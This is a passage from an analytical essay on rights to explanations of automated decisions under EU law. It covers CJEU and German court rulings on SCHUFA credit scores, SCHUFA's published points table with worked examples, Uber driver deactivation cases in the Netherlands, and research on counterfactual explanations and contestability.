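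Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest change may not be the most useful one. They often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals, chosen based on what the person can change and how likely the change is. They leave the way of measuring a change's size to each setting and note that philosophers have not agreed on one either. A European lender therefore has much the same freedom as an American lender has in choosing a comparison group. It could tell the applicant to wait for their accounts to age when a modest rise in income would also have brought approval.

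A single counterfactual may also fall short of the CJEU's test, which requires the company to explain which data it used. If the lender mentions only income, the applicant does not learn that it also considered the age of their accounts. It would be safer to list the data first and then give two or three changes that would have altered the result.

Counterfactuals describe what a model does, whether or not its behavior makes sense. Wachter and colleagues describe someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. A lender with that prejudice could truthfully tell an applicant that being a Capricorn would have got them the loan. The applicant would learn something important about the lender, but the explanation would give them no reason to accept the decision.

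### What people make of the explanations

Research on how people respond to such explanations gives the courts little help in choosing a format. In a 2018 paper, *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Reuben Binns and colleagues reported three experiments in which they described automated decisions to people, explained them in different styles, and asked how just the decisions seemed. One style gave how strongly each input had counted, another what change would have altered the result, a third a similar past case, and a fourth statistics about people in the same categories.

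The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. CK would have received a single explanation, so this evidence suggests its style might have done little to make the refusal feel fairer. But the experiments measured whether people thought a decision was just, and an explanation can help someone spot an error without making the decision seem more just.

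In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), Laura State and colleagues used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to ask legal experts about explanations that current technical methods produced for a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and noted that the company and the applicant want different things from them. The study was qualitative, so it cannot measure how common these problems are. Still, a lender can hardly assume that its customers will understand explanations that legal experts struggled with.

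### Who gets to see the trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet could object that a real explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU allowed for that objection but did not let the company decide the matter itself. A company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part.

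Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act excluded access, as a general rule, when it would endanger a business or trade secret, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a national parliament cannot fix the result in advance.

This was a large change from German law a decade earlier. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's top civil court, allowed a credit bureau to keep the formula behind its scores almost completely secret. The bureau could withhold the weight of each element and the make-up of the groups with which it compared people, according to Blasek (2025). The court held that secrecy took priority over the individual's interest in transparency, because the legislature had intended it to.

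Disclosure to a court suits cases where gaming or copying is a real danger. The lender in the example could show a judge its whole points table and tell the applicant only their own points and the cut-off. The judge could check that the two matched, which the applicant could not do alone. But this check happens only if someone brings a case. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for years, and a company that expects them to give up has little reason to disclose much at the start.

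### When a score is the decision

The phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK's contract, and credit bureaus have long used this division of labour to avoid explaining themselves. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), describes it as a game of ping-pong in which the bank referred a rejected customer to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, and SCHUFA replied that it supplied only a probability and the bank made the decision.

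In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and significantly affect someone, and the right to an explanation applies to these decisions. A credit bureau whose scores in practice determine who gets a loan must therefore itself provide an explanation.

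The ruling left applicants to show that the bank had relied on the score, though they could not see how it had decided. In 2025 the appeal court in Nuremberg put this burden on the applicant and did not require the credit bureau to help, reasoning that the bureau could not see how its customers made their decisions either (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). Only the bank, which was not being sued, knew whether it had relied on the score.

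On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases against SCHUFA. In the leading case, I ZR 227/25, SCHUFA had sent a man a letter in October 2023 with a table of every score it had given out about him over the previous year. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that SCHUFA's estimates of the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, though all of these had gone to the same bank. The letter did not explain why they differed by a factor of ten.

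The letter also rated each type of data about him on a scale from "++" to "–". The types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the volume of credit in use and the length of the credit history (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). SCHUFA calculates its scores by matching a person with groups of people who had similar data in the past. The parties disputed how much each type of data contributed.

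The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell the man how it weighted the criteria that influenced his score most, and how informative the score was, but had not required it to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed. In all four cases, the Federal Court set the Dresden judgments aside "insofar as it was decided against the defendant", in Rijo's translation, and sent the cases back for a new hearing.

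SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed anyone. The Federal Court held that the right to an explanation arises only if a third party relied mainly on the score when deciding on a contract. This probably excludes the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and never sends to lenders. The Dresden court must now check SCHUFA's claim. The claimants must also rewrite parts of their requests, because the Federal Court found phrases such as "most strongly" too vague to enforce.

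But the court's reasoning was much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result, because it changed what applicants have to prove. They now need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected with it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges expressly rejected the stricter approach of six appeal courts, including Nuremberg. They also rejected an argument based on German banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice.

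The Federal Court also held that SCHUFA's letter of 2023 would not be a sufficient explanation where a score had been decisive. SCHUFA would have to explain what criteria led to each rating from "++" to "–", how it weighed the types of data, and obvious puzzles such as the widely different scores for the same bank. It could not refuse simply by asserting that all this was a trade secret. If it has a specific secret to protect, a court or authority must weigh the interests, as the CJEU requires.

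This goes further than a counterfactual would. Suppose SCHUFA had told the man that one fewer missed payment would have raised his score above a bank's threshold. That would have been useful, but it would not have explained how SCHUFA weighed his payment record against his credit history or why his scores had fluctuated. German claimants now have a strong argument for asking about both.

Hubrig welcomes the easier proof but calls the requirement of harm a disastrous course to set. She argues that people can look inside the system only after they have lost the loan or the flat, so a right meant to give them control over their data becomes a way to limit damage afterwards. The wording of the GDPR leaves some room for her view, because it requires information about the logic "at least" where a decision significantly affects someone. Anyone can still ask SCHUFA for the data it holds about them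 before applying for anything, and correct mistakes, but they cannot demand in advance an account of how SCHUFA would weigh those data. That is a real loss for someone about to look for a flat, and SCHUFA has only partly made up for it by introducing a simpler score.

### Three laws with different triggers

A person refused credit in the EU may now have a right to an explanation under any of three laws. The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers consumer loans. The AI Act covers a list of uses of artificial intelligence that lawmakers consider high-risk, including credit scoring.

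| Law | What triggers the right | Who has to explain | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a score on which someone else relies heavily | The company that made the automated decision, which may be a credit bureau | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
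| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation using the system | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

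The directive is the easiest of the three to use for someone refused a loan. The processing only has to be part of the assessment, so the directive still applies if a bank employee takes the final decision, and the applicant does not have to show that a score was decisive. An ordinary phone contract is not a credit agreement, however, so a customer in CK's position would still depend on the GDPR.

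Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it has no role in credit scoring because the directive already covers that. Article 86 might still help a phone customer if an employee had weighed the score together with other information and then refused the contract. The GDPR's right to an explanation would not apply, because the decision would not be solely automated, but the decision would still rest partly on a high-risk system.

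Germany's law implementing the directive also responds to the CJEU's 2023 ruling by adding a section on scoring to the country's data protection act. That section has been in force since 20 November 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had complained in February that the draft failed to create the legal certainty it was meant to provide, and objected in particular to a complete ban on using address data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR itself, including its rules on access requests and automated decisions, in a package known as the digital omnibus.

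### Explaining a decision and defending it

Górski doubts that explanations of this kind do borrowers much good. He describes a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but nothing changes for the people concerned. Some explanations contain too little, such as a general notice that an AI system was involved, and others too much, such as formulas and weights with no indication of how they apply to the person's situation.

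The CJEU's test deals with both quite well. A general notice fails because it does not tell the person which of their data the company used, and a bare formula fails because it is not intelligible. The German judgments add that a company must clear up obvious contradictions. If courts apply these standards, the fiction will be harder to maintain, although CK's wait suggests how long a company can delay giving an explanation.

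The ruling does not resolve Górski's deeper objection. Drawing on the philosophy of science, he distinguishes how someone arrives at a conclusion from how they defend it, and he applies this to judges. A judge may reach a verdict by intuition but must still justify it by law. He argues that technical explanations show only how a decision was reached, while borrowers need a justification. The CJEU does not require one. Dun & Bradstreet would have to tell CK that it had used, say, her address, and how, but not why an address should count. The Federal Court explicitly stated a related limit when it held that the GDPR gives people no right to learn how informative a score is or how sound the science behind it is.

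If companies only had to justify their decisions, a company could write a respectable defence that had little to do with how its model worked, leaving the borrower worse informed than before. Górski avoids this by asking for a technical explanation as well as a legal justification. A court could test the justification against the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The lender in the example would first have to show that the age of the applicant's accounts earned 120 points out of 200, then argue that account age is relevant to whether this person can repay this loan. A court could reject that argument even if the lender had calculated the points correctly.

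## Germany's redesigned credit score: a formula people can add up themselves

While SCHUFA was still defending its old scores in court, it replaced them with one that people can work out from a published table. According to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, the old method used about 250 data points and produced a separate score for each of six industries. Consumers could look up only the base score. The new score, launched on 17 March 2026, has twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, so the change affects almost every adult in Germany.

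In 2022 SCHUFA offered an online simulator with 1,800 possible combinations of answers but kept the formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022). It describes its later decision to disclose the formula as voluntary, while Huertas notes that commentators thought the EU court's rulings had left it little choice. Publishing the old formula would not have been enough, because people could not have added up its 250 data points themselves. SCHUFA says that simplifying the score made the openness possible.

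### Adding up one score

Suppose a nurse has lived in the same flat and used the same bank for just over ten years. She has no credit card and no loans, and she has never left a bill unpaid. The table gives the point values SCHUFA publishes for each criterion, with any gaps filled from the consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026).

| Criterion | Point values | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
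| Payment defaults | 264 for none; 100 for one just settled, 135 after a year, 152 after two years | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 at first, 3 from three months, 12 from one year, 23 from four, 49 from ten, 69 from 20; 18 for having none | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 at first, 14 from six months, 23 from one year, 59 from five, 74 from ten, 81 from 15; 24 for having none | 24 |
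| Time at current address | 0 at first, 6 from seven months, rising yearly to 63 at ten years; 75 from 15, 94 from 20 | 63 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0 if under a year; 36 if over two years or none | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for three or more | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 for none or one, 71 for two, 40 for three, 0 for four or more | 99 |
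| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 for none; 0 for three or more | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 61 for none or up to three years; 0 for more than six years | 61 |
| Credit status | 19 for an instalment loan repaid properly, 9 for never having one, 0 for one that is open or ended badly | 9 |
| Mortgage, or a guarantee for one | 55 for yes, 0 for no | 0 |
| Identity check on record | 38 for yes, 0 for no | 38 |
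| Total | 100 to 999 | 826 |

Her 826 points put her in the top band, which starts at 776 according to Expatica, a website for foreigners in Germany. If she had an unpaid default, she would have no score, and SCHUFA would tell the company only that a default exists.

Suppose she moves to another city for a better job and opens an account with a cheaper bank there, while keeping her old one. Her address points fall from 63 to 0 and she loses 35 for the new account, so she drops to 728 and out of the top band. Her higher salary does not help, because none of the twelve criteria covers income or savings. If she later closes the old account and SCHUFA stops counting it, she could lose another 49 points, for a total of 147. By comparison, someone who defaulted on a bill and settled it a year ago loses 129 points for that default.

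### What people can do with the table

Unlike the recipient of SCHUFA's 2023 letter, with its ratings from "++" to "–", the nurse can check the sum and knows exactly which two events lowered her score and by how much. She also knows that if she does nothing, she will gain 6 points for her new address after seven months and, a year after opening the account, regain the 35 points she lost for opening it.

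People can also use the table to see which steps would lower their score. Getting a first credit card is one, even though older cards earn more points. SCHUFA gives 24 points for having no card, on the grounds that there is then no credit risk, and none for a card in its first six months. A year later the card earns 23 points, still one fewer than having no card. Similarly, according to SCHUFA, someone with no bank contract gets 18 points and someone whose only contract is a year old gets 12. An applicant could not learn any of this from an American refusal letter that said "age of oldest credit card".

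People can also spot errors in their data and see how much those errors could affect their score, although correcting them may be harder. One man told a consumer advice centre that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move to his current address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA would correct the date only if he paid for an official certificate of registration, and he never learned where the wrong date had come from.

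Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for gaming suggest that SCHUFA can publish most of the table without inviting the manipulation it once feared. The points for age are as hard to game as in the earlier example, and hardly anyone would take out a mortgage to gain 55 points. The criteria on inquiries leave some room for gaming. SCHUFA advises people who want several new accounts or cards to apply within 28 days, because it then counts the applications only once. Following that advice raises a person's score without making them any more likely to pay their bills.

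A bigger worry is that people will give up sensible choices to protect their points. Customers have told advice centres that they feel forced to consider how every change of provider will affect their score. A person who stays with an expensive bank for this reason looks slightly more creditworthy even though they have less money.

### What the simplification cost

SCHUFA says the new score still predicts defaults very well and that its business customers' tests confirmed this. It has not published a figure that would let outsiders compare the new score with the old one, such as the share of people who later defaulted that each score had placed in its lowest bands.

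It has published how many people changed band. Huertas reports that 83% stayed in the same one, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, usually from "excellent" to "good". If those shares held for all 68 million people on file, more than five million would have moved down. These percentages are little help in judging accuracy, because they would be the same whether the new score was right or wrong about the people it moved.

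Research on other data suggests that a credit score people can read may predict about as well as one they cannot. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, disputed the assumption, once held by many computer scientists, that readable models must predict worse. It dealt mainly with tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as debts and missed payments. Many different models often predict about equally well on such data, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Finding it can take more work than training a complicated model, and companies can make money from a formula that nobody else can copy. Rudin therefore suggested that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs as well.

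In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran a competition with several universities. The task was to build an opaque model from data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model made of small scores that combine into a larger one. Rudin and Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that this model was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

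The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), using records of about 7,000 defendants in Florida. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Dressel and Farid contrasted these two inputs with the 137 in COMPAS, but the maker of COMPAS replied that the risk score used only six of them.

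This result shows that a simple rule can match a commercial product, but it is weaker evidence about credit. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the records contained little that could predict reoffending. Without that information, a more complicated model can't make better predictions. A credit bureau's repayment records may well contain more information that such a model could use.

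Broader tests have since supported much of Rudin's argument. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. The readable ones were generalized additive models, which calculate a separate contribution from each input and add them up. SCHUFA's table has the same structure, with steps instead of smooth curves. After 68,500 training runs, the researchers concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

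The steps could still make the score less accurate. In Lumadjeng and colleagues' loan experiment, dropping most of the features hardly affected accuracy, but splitting the rest into "high" and "low" reduced it greatly. SCHUFA's bands are finer, with more than a dozen for time at an address but only four for each kind of inquiry. On this evidence, dropping most of the 250 data points may have reduced the score's accuracy less than grouping the rest into bands.

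Simple models perform far worse than neural networks on images, sound or free text, and the simplest also fall behind on tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on 51 datasets in *TabArena* (2025), and linear models, which give each input a single fixed weight, came near the bottom. The leaders included neural networks that had already learned from other tables, and combinations of decision trees.

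Adding up points also works badly when two factors together raise the risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of a missed payment and heavy card use, a scorecard that added the separate effects would put the extra risk at 8 percentage points instead of 20. SCHUFA could add a thirteenth criterion for a combination like this, but each addition would make the table harder to use.

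### Why moving house should count

Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, collected complaints about the new score from advice centres across the country between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published on 18 June, is a qualitative study of the cases that advisers found particularly striking. vzbv says the study does not show how common the problems are.

Some complaints are about missing information. People whose rating had fallen from "excellent" to "acceptable" did not know which criteria were responsible, and those who wrote to SCHUFA sometimes received only a general description of the method or no reply. A man with more than €300,000 in liquid savings and no debts was indignant at his score of 695. He could have learned from the table that savings do not count, so part of the problem may be that people had not found the table or had not applied it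 to their own case.

Other people understood the rule and objected to it. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A man who regularly compared providers was annoyed to lose points for switching to cheaper ones, and another customer could not see why living on credit for longer should earn a better score. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risks.

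Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain why publishing a formula does not end such complaints. They call a model inscrutable if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it, and nonintuitive if people understand its rule but cannot see why the rule should hold. A clear description of the rule addresses inscrutability, but people faced with a nonintuitive model also need to know why the rule is as it is. Selbst and Barocas argue that American credit law, the GDPR and most technical work on explanation deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

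Selbst and Barocas argue that when people are told how a model decides, they usually judge by intuition whether its rules are justified. A reader of SCHUFA's table sees that an unpaid bill lowers the score and finds that reasonable without further argument. This works in obvious cases, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and people cannot tell by intuition whether a strange pattern is real or a mistake. They therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

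SCHUFA has partly explained its reasons. It says that, statistically, people who have lived at an address for only a short time or who apply for many accounts and cards are more likely to get into payment difficulties. It explains that mortgage holders default less often because banks check them thoroughly and they usually have stable finances.

SCHUFA replies to its critics that it has already reduced the influence of inquiries, from 40% of the old bank score to about 20% of the new one. The published table supports the figure for the new score, since the two criteria on inquiries account for 216 of the 999 points. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is also working on a solution for people who lose points when they switch from a long-standing contract. SCHUFA told Jäger that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score and that the new score can improve quickly. It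 also says that age, sex, origin and name are not among the criteria.

These replies give the direction of each effect but not its size. A person who has just moved may be slightly more likely to default or three times as likely, so the nurse cannot tell whether losing 63 points is proportionate. SCHUFA could publish default rates for people who have recently moved and for otherwise similar long-term residents. It could also publish how much less accurately the score would predict defaults without the address criterion. If the difference were negligible, there would be little reason to penalise people for moving. The remark about young people also needs corresponding figures for older people. Although age is not a criterion, up to 244 points depend on how long someone has had a bank contract, a credit card and an address.

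Even a real statistical pattern can be a poor reason to charge someone more for a loan. A nurse who moved for a better job, for example, could fairly say that the average for people who move doesn't describe her. vzbv wants bureaus to have some way to consider individual hardship, which a fixed table of points cannot do.

### Scores that consumers still do not see

SCHUFA promised that consumers and companies would see the same number, but in most cases they do not yet. In March 2026 about a quarter of the companies that had used the old industry scores had switched to the new one, and SCHUFA expected half to have switched by the end of the year. Banks need their supervisor's approval first, so the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. A consumer adviser quoted by Jäger pointed out that, in the meantime, people cannot tell which score a company is using. The nurse may know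 that she has 728 points but be turned down because of an old score, a percentage that nobody has explained to her.

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA has other new products alongside the new score, as summarised in IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026). Banks can already buy a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights, and SCHUFA plans more specialised scores. Business customers can also order extra information from a pool of up to 40 items, such as how many loans a person has and how much they owe on loans and leases. SCHUFA rejected the charge that it was less open than it claimed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

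IT Finanzmagazin, which had praised the reform, complains that SCHUFA advertised complete transparency while selling companies things that consumers could not see. This complaint seems right. The magazine does not blame banks for wanting more detail, since a bank would be foolish to judge a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. But if twelve criteria were enough for every lender, there would be less demand for a mortgage score and 40 additional items. Some of the complexity that SCHUFA removed from the public score may have moved into these other products.

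### What section 37a adds

Section 37a, the scoring provision that Germany added to its federal data protection act in November, may apply to some of those products. It is the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, according to vzbv, and sets requirements for transparency and for the data that bureaus may use. People still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR. The main change for consumers, according to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026), is that SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most.

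For the twelve-criteria score, this duty adds little to what SCHUFA had already published. It matters more for the old industry scores that banks may use until 2028, and for the mortgage score if the section covers it. In June, vzbv was unsure whether the new rules would reliably apply to every external credit score. The duty would still apply if SCHUFA changed its policy and withdrew the table it had published voluntarily, and it also applies to rival bureaus that have published nothing similar.

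The limits on data could directly affect the twelve criteria. An early draft prohibited bureaus from scoring minors and from using people's names, addresses, information from social networks or bank accounts, and sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Bitkom opposed the ban on addresses. That ban would clearly stop a bureau from marking someone down for living in a poor neighbourhood, but it might not stop SCHUFA from counting how long someone has lived at an address, because that number does not reveal where the address is.

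## Drivers suspended by Uber: what a person needs to prove a decision wrong

Many people who complained about SCHUFA's new score accepted the data behind it and objected to the rule. A driver whom Uber blocks for fraud is more likely to accept the rule and deny breaking it. That driver needs evidence about one decision, and Uber holds most of it.

Uber's software used to block drivers' accounts automatically when it flagged suspected fraud or when passengers' ratings were too low. The blocks were temporary, except that drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were blocked.

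### What the drivers asked for and what the court ordered

A group of drivers, mainly from London, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), reports that they used the GDPR to ask how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Four drivers also wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts.

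Those four drivers lost at first. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber told the district court that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two employees of a risk team had to agree before it closed an account. The court believed this and concluded that the decisions were not automated, so the drivers had no right to an explanation. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) describes a separate case a month later, in which the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers. But Uber had not appeared in court, so that judgment reveals little about how a court would weigh disputed evidence.

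In three judgments on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the requests for information. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every signal of fraud by hand, but, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found no evidence that this was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no example of the team contacting a blocked driver and then deciding, based on the conversation, whether to close the account.

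The court ordered Uber to give drivers the personal data it had based the closures on, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and whether Uber had used them lawfully. Metikoš adds that the companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the rough weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The court rejected one driver's request.

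Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. The court said this did not justify withholding everything, because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court also rejected their argument that telling drivers about fraud allegations would undermine the platforms' security.

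### One driver who got an explanation

Six months later, Uber had still told two of the drivers nothing about the automated flags that had triggered the reviews of their accounts. The district court refused to cap the penalty, which was growing by €4,000 a day and had by then passed half a million euros, according to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023). The judge suspected that Uber might be withholding information deliberately, to avoid revealing how its business worked.

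Uber had given a third driver an explanation, which the court found sufficient for the time being. Uber told him that an automated rule used the number of cancelled rides that had earned him a fee, the number of rides he had completed, and the ratio between the two. The rule flagged possible fraud because he had collected too many cancellation fees in a short period. The driver objected that he still did not know what ratio would make someone a suspect. Uber answered that disclosing the ratio would make it "childishly easy" to cheat up to just below the limit, and the judge agreed.

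Suppose a driver completed 40 rides in a week and collected fees for 20 cancelled ones, a ratio of 0.5. With Uber's explanation and their own trip records, they can check those 20 cancellations. If six turn out to be duplicates, the correct number is 14 and the ratio falls to 0.35. This proves an error in the data, but not that the flag was wrong, because the secret limit might be 0.4 or 0.3. A judge who could see the limit could quickly check whether 0.35 exceeds it. The court's solution is a sensible way to protect Uber's secret, but it leaves that comparison to someone other than the driver.

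### A fine for the procedure

The largest penalty came from the Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 after 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022.

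According to the European Data Protection Board, the Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects and had told drivers too little about them. The ban has exceptions, for example where a contract makes such decisions necessary, but *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that even then the company must let people contest the decision and have a human intervene. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, but no court has yet given a final decision.

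If the fine survives, it will establish that Uber decided unlawfully, but not that any of the 171 drivers was innocent. As of October 2023, the Amsterdam courts had not ruled on the innocence of the drivers in their cases either, because the dispute was still over what Uber had to tell the drivers. An accused driver wants much more than this. The Dutch contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business came closer to addressing the problem in May 2025, when it found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short of the guidelines on effective ways to raise a grievance as well as on transparency.

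### When a human is involved

Metikoš welcomed the appeal rulings but criticised the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. An algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and the affected person has just as much reason to want an explanation. Under the court's reading, a company could avoid explaining its software by giving its reviewers slightly more to do. Metikoš preferred the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

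The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, closes much of this gap for people who work through apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. It covers decisions that automated systems support as well as those they make. A platform must tell workers in advance the main factors its systems use, the importance of each, and the grounds on which it may suspend an account. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss the facts with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

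Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a driver's position depends on whether their country has acted. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, which supported the Amsterdam drivers, predicted in 2023 that the directive would be "a pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. The directive does not help drivers in London. According to Rijo, the United Kingdom also replaced its version of the GDPR's restriction on significant automated decisions in February 2026 with a rule that generally permits them, subject to safeguards.

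### Why an explanation may reveal only a nearby error

A counterfactual explanation for the driver with 20 cancellation fees might be that Uber would not have flagged them if they had collected 15. That helps a driver avoid being flagged again, but a driver who has lost their account may not get another chance to drive for Uber and needs to contest the decision.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König ask what a person can prove with an explanation of this kind. They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It can get the facts wrong, as when a platform closes an honest driver's account, or it can misjudge what the recorded data support. Suppose a platform suspends drivers whose chance of being honest is 50% or less. Some honest drivers will look suspicious, and the platform has accepted the risk of suspending them. But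 if the data, properly analysed, give a driver an 80% chance of being honest and the model estimates 40%, the suspension violates the platform's own standard.

Many researchers hoped that explanations that conflicted with common sense would expose such failures. A suspended driver might learn that someone with an almost identical record kept their account, and conclude that the platform had made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the driver is right to expect similar people to get the same decision, the mistake may have been letting the other person keep their account.

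Their abstract counterexample can be illustrated with drivers. Each driver has a number x between 0 and 1 that equals the true chance that the driver is honest. The model wrongly estimates this chance as 2x for drivers with x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest. The platform keeps a driver only if the estimate is above 0.5.

| x | True chance of being honest | Model's estimate | What the platform should do | What it does |
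|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Suspend | Suspend |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Suspend | Keep |

The paper places the second person at 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5, so this example uses 0.26 to avoid a tie. The driver at 0.20 learns that a slightly higher number would have prevented the suspension, and can fairly say that the platform is treating two very similar people differently. But the true chance for both is well below 0.5, so if the platform corrected its mistake, it would suspend the second driver too.

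The same thing happens with LIME, which approximates the model near one person's data with a simple weighted sum. For a driver at 0.6, LIME would correctly show that a higher x lowers the model's estimate. The model has this relationship backwards, since drivers with a higher x are more honest, yet its decision is right for this driver and for everyone within 0.1 of them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for "anchors", which are sets of conditions that almost guarantee a particular outcome. Most models make some mistakes, so an explanation that reveals one near a person's data doesn't prove that the decision about that person was wrong.

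### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards.

The first is disagreement between equally good models. Some of the choices developers make when training a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose Uber could have trained 100 such models to detect fraud, and 70 would flag a particular driver while 30 would not. If the driver's data warrant a flag, 30 of the models are wrong, and if they don't, 70 are. Uber therefore had at least a 30% chance of choosing a model that misjudged this driver, assuming the data were correct and Uber had no good reason to prefer the model it used.

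I think this is the weakest of the three grounds. A 30% chance of error is a good reason for someone to look at the case again, but it doesn't show that this driver's flag was wrong. Agreement among all the models wouldn't prove the flag right either, because models trained on the same records can share a mistake. And the rule that flagged the third driver in Amsterdam may have been a simple limit chosen by a person, in which case there would be no family of trained models to compare.

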